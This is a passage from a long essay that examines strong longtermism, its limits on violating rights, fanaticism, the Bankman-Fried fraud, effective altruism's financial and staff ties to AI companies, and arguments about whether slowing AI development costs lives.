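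The paper's argument does not apply where acting on it would violate serious rights. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* for general readers includes this limit, and Wilkinson points it out in *How to neglect the long term*. A critic who accuses strong longtermists of arguing that future people override the rights of the living would need to cite a different text.

Greaves and MacAskill also limit their claim about value by comparing the best near-future benefits with far-future benefits that are attainable "without net near-future harm". That would exclude a plan to ruin this century for the sake of a much later one, but the word "net" means it would not exclude every harm. If a data centre gives 50 people asthma and speeds up a treatment that helps 5,000 others, the near future is better off overall, and the comparison does not take into account any complaint the 50 might have.

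Critics who read Greaves and MacAskill as dismissing the present have better evidence in the 2019 draft. There they wrote that, when evaluating actions, we can in the first instance "often simply ignore" all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, with short-run effects acting as "little more than tie-breakers". They also treated moral limits differently in the draft, assuming that when the stakes are very high, constraints and personal prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", so one ought simply to do whatever is best.

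The 2021 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" applies its argument only where there are no serious constraints, whereas the earlier version argued that the high stakes would outweigh them. It also narrows the claim from "a wide class" of decisions to the most important ones. Its opening definitions omit the earlier remark that near-term effects are little more than tie-breakers, and it instead denies that near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense. The method changed less than the tone, since the paper still holds that one can find the near-best options by looking first only at far-future effects.

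Longtermists now disagree about how many choices their view covers. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, distinguishes a minimal form, which the standard arguments support, from a more expansive one that would cover all or nearly all choices. It reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. The far future could settle an executive's decision about whether to fit filters to a gas turbine only if the expansive form were correct.

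In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book for general readers, MacAskill argues that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights. He writes that such violations rarely lead to a better future and would be wrong even when they did. This is a plainer and firmer position than the 2021 paper takes, because it settles what to do when respecting rights conflicts with improving the future.

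### Where the limits give way

The 2021 premise leaves out cases involving serious constraints, without saying that those constraints always take precedence. Greaves and MacAskill discuss one such atrocity in a footnote, where they consider whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution helped bring about a more liberal and democratic world. They think not, for two reasons. First, something close to an absolute ban becomes much more plausible when the constraint is as serious as the one against killing. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, and France could have had liberal democracy without the Terror.

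Both reasons are sensible, but the near-absolute ban protects people more reliably than the argument from alternatives. That argument is a prediction, and it won't restrain anyone who is convinced that no alternative exists, as people who accept the race argument for building AI often are. The ban, however, comes from ordinary morality, and nothing in the case for strong longtermism supports it. A utilitarian who thinks only totals matter could accept every step of the argument about value and still reject the ban.

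Many philosophers who believe in side constraints think these can be overridden when the stakes are extreme. It may be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible to kill one to save a million. If the constraint can be overridden for a million expected lives, and 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, then any action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion is enough to override it. Somebody at a large AI company could claim that much for almost any decision. If the risk of extinction is instead a constant 20 percent a century, far fewer future lives are expected, and the action would have to lower the risk by one in 50,000. That is harder to claim for issuing a press release or delaying a safety test.

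A defender could reply that the constraint against harming people can be overridden only to prevent a clear and likely danger, as in a war, and not because a tiny probability has been multiplied by a huge number of future lives. That seems right to most people. But it means rejecting the expected-value calculation in the cases where the magnitude argument depends on it.

Less serious moral constraints are easier to override. Greaves and MacAskill support their premise with Immanuel Kant's notorious view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and suggest that any plausible morality lets minor constraints give way when enough is at stake. Most of what critics accuse AI companies of, such as violating permits, making misleading statements about safety, and underpaying people who label data, is closer in seriousness to a lie than to an execution. The paper gives no test for distinguishing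 serious constraints from minor ones, but if the constraints against these acts count as minor, its exception for "serious" constraints will not protect the people affected.

Neglecting people is also much easier to justify than injuring them. Shivani, a philanthropist in the 2019 draft, has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as she can. At $4,000 a life, bednets would save two or three people. If she gives the money to AI safety instead, those people may die, but she has not broken any rule against harm. The argument for strong longtermism therefore applies to her in full, and it implies that she should leave present people unhelped when the money will do more for the far future.

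The premise about personal sacrifice is less reassuring here than it seems, because Shivani gives away $10,000 whichever option she chooses. The people who bear the loss live in malarial regions and had no part in the decision, and their loss enters the argument only as a small number weighed against a very large one. In an essay for Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach ask who should make such sacrifices and who gets to decide. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to asteroid defence, requisitioning factories for missile parts and ordering universities to work on tracking. Nobody proposes this, and they call it absurd because an asteroid is so unlikely to strike soon. Still, a government, unlike Shivani, can conscript people who disagree.

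Some moral theories hold that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's life. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of such views, including some that allow adding up benefits in certain cases. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction improves each future person's prospects very slightly, while a child with malaria could die, so these views give priority to helping the child.

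Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would rule out too many duties. One Briton's choice to fight in the Second World War, or one citizen's choice to vote, also makes only a tiny difference to any other individual, yet people clearly have a duty to act in at least some such cases. This is a fair reply, but they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. A health minister who moves money from a malaria ward to research on AI risk does give up that chance.

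### Certain losses and uncertain gains

Even readers who accept adding up benefits may object to relying on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such a gamble once the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning.

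Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a guaranteed modest benefit. Each gamble that follows has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize, until the last offers an enormous prize at tiny odds. Each step looks like an improvement, and if every step is one, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject some step, and at that step no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a trivial loss of probability. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* defends maximising expected value even in a single gamble with low odds and high stakes.

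Greaves and MacAskill are more hesitant and call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They tentatively conclude that the argument survives, because the odds may not be so tiny for a whole society. Cyclists wear helmets to guard against a risk of roughly one in a million, the chance of dying on a 35-mile ride, and spending $1 billion on AI safety might lower the risk from AI by more than one in 100,000. The argument is weaker for an individual, because at the same rate a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion.

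The objection is weaker against people who think catastrophe is likely, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does. It regains some strength when a company uses the danger to defend a particular act, because the defense depends on how much the act changes the probability of catastrophe, which could be close to zero even if the danger is large.

The change could also be in the wrong direction. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill admit to "an uncomfortable feeling of picking numbers" when they estimate what a longtermist project will achieve. A donor who funded an AI safety laboratory ten years ago might have made the technology safer, or might have helped to start a race. If the two effects are about equally likely and equally large, the expected value is near zero, even if 10<sup>16</sup> people live in the future.

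Greaves and MacAskill reply that bednets have unknown long-run effects too. A child who survives malaria may have descendants who do great good or great harm, so choosing the familiar charity does not avoid the problem. They also doubt that reasonable people could put the benefit of AI safety work as low as 0.001 lives per $100, although they are less sure of this when people hold a range of estimates rather than a single one. The comparison with bednets is a good answer for a donor choosing between two kinds of help, but it is a much weaker defense of hurting people, because if nobody can predict the distant effects of either course, the injury is the only consequence everybody can foresee.

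The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this point about politics in his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, before the word "longtermism" existed. He observed that revolutionaries who believe a perfect society is possible will think any sacrifice is justified, because the goal is everyone's happiness for ever. Berlin answered that we can be sure only of the sacrifice. In his account, people die, the ideal remains unrealised, and those in charge get used to demanding more deaths.

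Berlin's warning fits some longtermist goals better than others. He was writing about people who promised a final harmony, which he thought impossible because genuine human values, such as liberty and equality, conflict. His warning applies less to a scientist who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic so that people can survive and go on disagreeing about how to live.

Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe, however, also includes a future in which humanity survives indefinitely but never reaches "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest possible control over nature. He writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might be a catastrophe. Somebody who accepts sacrifices today so that humanity can reach technological maturity is pursuing an ideal, and Berlin's warning applies to them directly. Stopping a bomb and speeding up the arrival of superintelligence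 can both "reduce existential risk" in Bostrom's sense, so a listener cannot tell from the phrase alone which sort of sacrifice somebody is proposing.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried is the hard case for anyone who says effective altruists reject harmful means, because he was for a time the movement's most famous donor. He ran FTX, an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrency, and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda. A year later, a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that customers had lost $8 billion.

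The verdict established that Bankman-Fried had deliberately deceived people to get their money, but not why, since prosecutors had to prove his intent and not his moral theory. His lawyers argued for a lighter sentence partly because customers were expected to be repaid through the bankruptcy, which raised some of the money by selling FTX's stake in Anthropic. Judge Kaplan rejected this argument, comparing him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back. Someone who believes in side constraints would agree with the judge that taking the money was wrong when Bankman-Fried did it, whatever the bet returned.

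Bankman-Fried was unusually frank about risk. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to, with a caveat about how to interpret the doubling. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Philosophers call this willingness to keep playing fanaticism, and it resembles the way he ran his companies.

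His beliefs about moral rules are harder to establish. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds did not work. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for leniency, so she had a reason to blame him, but her testimony fits the answers he gave Cowen.

After the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox asked him in a private message whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. Futurism reported that he replied "Yeah", then added that this was not all of it but "a lot". He described having to play a "dumb game" in which people say the right things so everyone will like them. He later said he had not meant the messages to be public.

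The answer can be read in two ways. If "ethics stuff" meant his whole commitment to doing good, then he was an ambitious man using philosophy for his reputation, and longtermism explains little about the fraud. But he and Piper had been discussing whether a person may do wrong for the sake of a greater good, so he may have been admitting only that his stated respect for moral limits was false. In that case, he may have sincerely believed that the money would do more good in his hands. Ellison's account supports this second reading, though his luxurious lifestyle counts somewhat against it.

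MacAskill was sure that such conduct broke with the movement's principles. In *A personal statement on FTX*, posted days after the collapse, he wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should "strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and pointed to passages from his own book and Toby Ord's. He added that anyone who thinks he is the exception is fooling himself. He also conceded that he had probably been wrong to consider worries about the misuse of these ideas speculative.

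The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* noted that some people found the response odd because the movement is so closely associated with judging actions by their results. Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, blamed "profound philosophical errors" for enabling the collapse. The texts support MacAskill in this argument. Fraud violates the side constraints in his definition of effective altruism, and the 2021 case for strong longtermism covers donations and careers, not theft. But Bankman-Fried could have acted as he did without misreading expected-value reasoning, by accepting it without the constraints and being as willing to gamble as it then permits.

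There was also nobody to enforce the published limits. In a comment on MacAskill's statement, a man who said he was married to Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder, wrote that she and many others had parted ways with Bankman-Fried in early 2018, at least partly over his business ethics. Effective altruists accepted his money for four more years. The episode shows that a written commitment to honesty did not protect FTX's customers. It cannot show that longtermism makes people dishonest, because other charities have taken money from crooks, and Bernard Madoff ran a bigger fraud without any theory about the future.

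Bankman-Fried did not use future people as his excuse in court either. He testified that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. If the welfare of future people influenced him, it did so earlier and in private, when he was deciding what to do with other people's money.

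## How closely are the AI companies tied to effective altruism?

An AI company can take money from effective altruists, employ them, share their fear of a catastrophe, or accept strong longtermism. A programmer can join a company that effective altruists funded without accepting strong longtermism, but critics often treat evidence for one of these ties as evidence for all four. Money and staff have moved mainly between the movement and two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of the four best-known companies have all voiced fears about AI, but strong longtermism is hard to find at any of them.

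### OpenAI's grant and board seat

Open Philanthropy began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna to give away his fortune. In March 2017, when Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was running Open Philanthropy, it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a proposal that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected this influence to do more good than the money.

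Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant concerned the next few decades. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than groups that worked only on the risks. It was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". This is expected-value reasoning, but it applies to people alive in 2037 as well as to people born in the year 3000, and the grant page contains no estimate of how many people might live in the future.

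Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, but the ties still make it hard to regard Open Philanthropy as a detached judge of OpenAI.

Karnofsky held the seat for a few years and had left by the time the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. What he achieved there is unclear. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one participant recalled that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, which suggests that OpenAI did not badly need the money. Another comment was that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes.

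### Anthropic's early investors

Anthropic relied much more heavily on people close to the movement. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, led the round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. The following year, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested.

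FTX and Alameda paid $500 million for about 8 percent of Anthropic, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. If all of that money went into Anthropic's second funding round, Bankman-Fried's firms supplied about six-sevenths of the round.

FTX's bankruptcy ended the connection. A Delaware court approved a sale of FTX's Anthropic shares after the company reached a compromise with customers who had objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. In March 2024 the estate arranged to sell most of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, was an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, which took nearly $500 million worth. The estate sold the rest about two months later for $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion.

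By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to the prospectus for its share offering. The two early rounds make up $704 million of that, or 0.5 percent, and this includes money from investors with no link to effective altruism. The early money was still important, because Anthropic had nothing to sell in 2022 and might not have survived without it. But effective altruists do not finance the company today. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

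### Staff, family and denials

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and works at the company. He led the writing of the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that month. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Transformer's main funder is Moskovitz and Tuna's organisation, so it is not a source hostile to effective altruism.

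More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in the autumn of 2026, so even if all 60 still worked there, they would make up little more than 1 percent of the staff. Others may give without signing a pledge, and a few committed people at the top can matter more than hundreds lower down.

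Other senior figures at Anthropic besides Dario Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, who told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". They also quote Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow, who said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Daniela Amodei spoke a year before the Trump administration's attacks, so she was not simply responding to them, although Bankman-Fried had already made the label embarrassing.

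Several people at Anthropic had ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, Askell and the co-founder Jack Clark publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charities could do the most good. Ben Mann, whom Transformer calls a co-founder although the prospectus does not list him among the seven, published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

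Daniela Amodei's denial is the easiest to accept, because it is about a label, and people may choose their own. Her brother's denial is narrower than it sounds. Effective altruism has no membership list, so he can truthfully say he is not a member, but he advised the movement's largest funder, signed its best-known pledge and has one of its leaders as a brother-in-law. Askell's statement may be accurate about the company's official aims, but it describes the company's social world poorly. None of this shows that any of them accepts strong longtermism, since a person can keep the pledge by giving the whole 10 percent to malaria nets.

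### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, before effective altruism had a name. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was looking for a company at the front of research on transformative AI, with the best people, and named DeepMind and OpenAI as the two best fits. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014 and hardly needed a grant. Its main known link to the movement is its staff. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

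xAI has few known ties apart from those of its founder, Elon Musk. MacAskill reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk, according to The Standard. Musk's own words come closer to longtermism than anything the other three chief executives have said. But when he called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy" in 2022, he was sharing publicity for it, which does not show that he had studied its arguments, including the one against violating people's rights.

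Crary also quotes Musk as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She sees longtermism in this, but an effective altruist would compare the good a dollar does in a rocket company with the good it does when spent on bednets, which Musk doesn't do here. An oil executive in 1950 could have made the same claim about providing cheap energy. If running a company is already charity, then expanding it is charity too, and anyone who complains about its pollution seems to be obstructing a good cause.

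| Company | Money from people close to the movement | Effective altruists on staff | Head has warned about AI | Head accepts strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million grant, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Anthropic | Much of its first $704 million | Yes, some of them senior | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Google DeepMind | No grant known | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence |
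| xAI | None known | Few known | Yes | Musk's 2022 posts suggest sympathy |

### What effective altruists believe

Employees who call themselves effective altruists may not be longtermists. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum in which 70 percent of respondents leaned left, 69 percent were male, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. The respondents' politics help explain why the Trump administration finds the movement a convenient opponent, but these figures don't measure how many respondents think the far future matters most.

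Spending is a better guide to priorities. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now advises other wealthy donors as well as Moskovitz and Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruist community. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. A funder that fully accepted strong longtermism would struggle to justify spending so much on people who are poor today, unless it thought it had run out of good ways to improve the far future.

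Some members did not initially welcome the movement's turn towards AI. In the AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October, said he had found it "a little bit off-putting" at first, but he has since changed his mind.

### The money from Anthropic's share sale

The balance of spending could change. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, and the company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

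Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. The company adds three shares for each one longer-serving staff give, and one for each share newer staff give. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism.

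Hardly any of the money has reached a charity yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders can withdraw their promises, and the share price fell below $83 within a week of the listing. The first gifts have also been fairly conventional. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, a present-day concern. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children.

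The pledges are also evidence about motive, but weaker evidence than they seem. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported from the prospectus that Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September. At $83 each they were worth about $20 billion, so if he keeps his promise he will still have about $4 billion. Someone who cared only about money would not give up the other $16 billion. But $4 billion is more than anyone can easily spend, and a founder may care more about influence. Pledging also brings a little influence at Anthropic, because staff who pledge shares to charity receive a special class of share that carries votes on certain company matters.

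### Belief and interest

Suppose a company's model earns $1 billion a month, and an internal test that no outsider will ever see shows that the model could help someone make a weapon. A chief executive who sincerely fears catastrophe should withdraw the model and lose the money, while one who cares about revenue should keep selling it unless a leak or a lawsuit would cost more. These motives should lead to different decisions only when safety is expensive and nobody is watching, so such cases seldom become public.

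Most public cases fit both explanations. In September, OpenAI scrapped a release after worrying tests. The decision cost it sales, which is consistent with belief, but releasing a dangerous model could have cost it far more. OpenAI made this decision despite having weaker ties to effective altruism than Anthropic, so membership of the movement does not reliably predict who will accept a loss for safety.

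Dario Amodei's public positions are just as hard to interpret. In 2025 he called for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. He also opposed a ten-year ban on regulating AI. Self-interest explains that position less easily, because regulation would bind his own company too. But Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon Valley see him as a "doomer" who wants to control AI and shut out the competition. Regulation can shut out competitors if only rich companies can afford to comply. To settle whether self-interest drives his positions, one would need to see him support a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

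Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank about the possible conflict. The company warns that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The business columnist Michael Hiltzik, in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the prospectus's 318 pages and was struck by how hard the company worked to tell investors that AI might be catastrophic. But a company gives up little by issuing such warnings, which protect it against shareholders who might later sue because nobody had told them of the risks.

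The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears AI much more than Hiltzik does, found the same document too reassuring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, the company will slow down substantially only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. If he is right, Anthropic gave investors a more commercial account of itself than it gives people who worry about AI.

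Anthropic seems to worry that money will change it. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but candidates motivated by money can guess the right answer.

The problem would remain even if AI leaders were sincere, because a sincere belief can be very profitable. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a "paradox" at Anthropic, whose founders wanted to put safety first but believed that leading on safety required building advanced models. Anyone who believes this has a moral reason to raise more money, sign more customers and train a bigger model. An ambitious executive would want to do these things anyway, so he may never notice a conflict between his moral beliefs and his financial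 interests.

The industry also selects for such beliefs. Of two researchers who were equally afraid of AI in 2021, one might have concluded that nobody should build it and the other that careful people should build it first. Only the second could have founded an AI company and become a billionaire. The people in charge of AI can therefore be sincere and still mostly be people whose convictions made them rich. Musk has an even clearer incentive. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, SpaceX has promised him extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

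Donations could weaken outside checks on AI leaders' judgment. Anthropic's new policy recommends that AI companies commission outside bodies to review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares could still hesitate to publish a damning report about its donors' employer. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone does not prove that, since a funder may think a pause is a bad idea.

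### Optimists outside the movement

Promises of a great future do not depend on effective altruism. OpenAI's founders promised to spread the benefits of AI widely in 2015, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy at first disagreed with them because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. Schmidt's argument that AGI could solve climate change has no known source in the movement, although he invested in Anthropic's first round.

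Some of the most optimistic executives are on the other side of the political dispute. Curi and Caputo report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are both trying to win over a hostile public with a more positive account of AI's benefits. Huang has publicly rebuked Amodei over chip exports. Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the data centres, so both companies gain if the public accepts more construction. A resident who objects to a new data centre may hear about AI's promised benefits from an executive who has no interest in effective altruism.

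## Does slowing AI down cost lives?

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the harshest version of the delay argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". If he is right, an official who slows the industry to protect a town's air is also responsible for the patients who die waiting for a cure.

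### What Andreessen, Amodei and Altman promise

Andreessen was mainly talking about people alive now. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, his examples of deaths that AI could prevent were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also thought the human population could grow to 50 billion, but his charge of murder doesn't depend on those extra people. He denies present harms, so he has no need to excuse them. His first lines, which 404 Media reproduced, say "We are being lied to" and list what "we are told", including that technology takes jobs, threatens health and ruins the environment.

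"Murder" is the wrong word for what he describes, because the law and most people distinguish killing someone from failing to save them. A strict utilitarian may ignore that distinction, but would then have to count the deaths AI causes in the same way. A columnist at Fortune asked the next day about the lives AI could end, and also doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI down in medicine. That doubt is a little less justified now, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would presumably cover the most capable medical systems.

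Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is more specific about the benefits. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that Amodei imagines AI helping to prevent or treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and to eliminate most cancers. If Amodei's forecast of five to ten years is right, most of the patients who would benefit are alive today. But in a passage that Lockwood picked out, Amodei was "very skeptical" that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one.

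Amodei does not use these promises to argue against caution. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. The interviewer in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* suggested to him that the big risk might be the human welfare lost through slow progress. Amodei replied that some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation and that he did not want to take "idle chances" with them, though he also opposed a pause. By September 2026 he wanted a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to slow down.

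Amodei also writes about harms that people face now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he warns of lasting job losses and says that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause. But he calls public hostility to data centres largely "a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries, which does little to address the complaints of people who live beside the gas turbines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential and that he asserts, without argument, that things can go well.

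Altman has come closer to the delay argument. In "Abundant Intelligence", a blog post from September 2025, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that nobody would want to choose between the two, and so argued for building more. The patients and students who might benefit are living people, as are the power stations' neighbours, whom the post doesn't mention. An earlier post, "The Gentle Singularity", is more open about the trade-off. In it, Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and expects the world to grow rich enough to try new policies in response. However, the workers have only his forecast that anyone will compensate them.

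### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space, a kind of count that none of these texts, written twenty years later, makes. He assumed that our local cluster of galaxies contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around each, which makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

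Bostrom argues against hurrying, although he grants that this looks like an overwhelming reason to do so. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would waste only 1 percent of a billion-year future, while extinction would waste all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by one in a hundred million.

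Those figures depend on civilisation lasting a very long time, which David Thorstad doubts. But a longtermist who accepts the magnitude argument should care far more about making AI safe than about getting it soon. The paper, which Elon Musk shared approvingly in 2022, argues for caution, but it has a misleading reputation, partly because of its title. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase in support of longtermism usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, not the loss from expanding late.

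Bostrom made an exception for people who care only about those who already exist. Someone with that view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the new technology arrives, and the second risk is a reason to want speed.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026) worked out that exception in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since without it everyone alive today will eventually die.

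In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everybody, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 if *x* is below 97 percent. The acceptable risk is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

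Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results, before any adjustment for people who care less about distant years:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
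| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model's wait is only eight months because the gain and loss from waiting are almost equal from the start. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's wait lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people also die during that year in the model, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the wait leads to the deaths of about 2 percent of the population.

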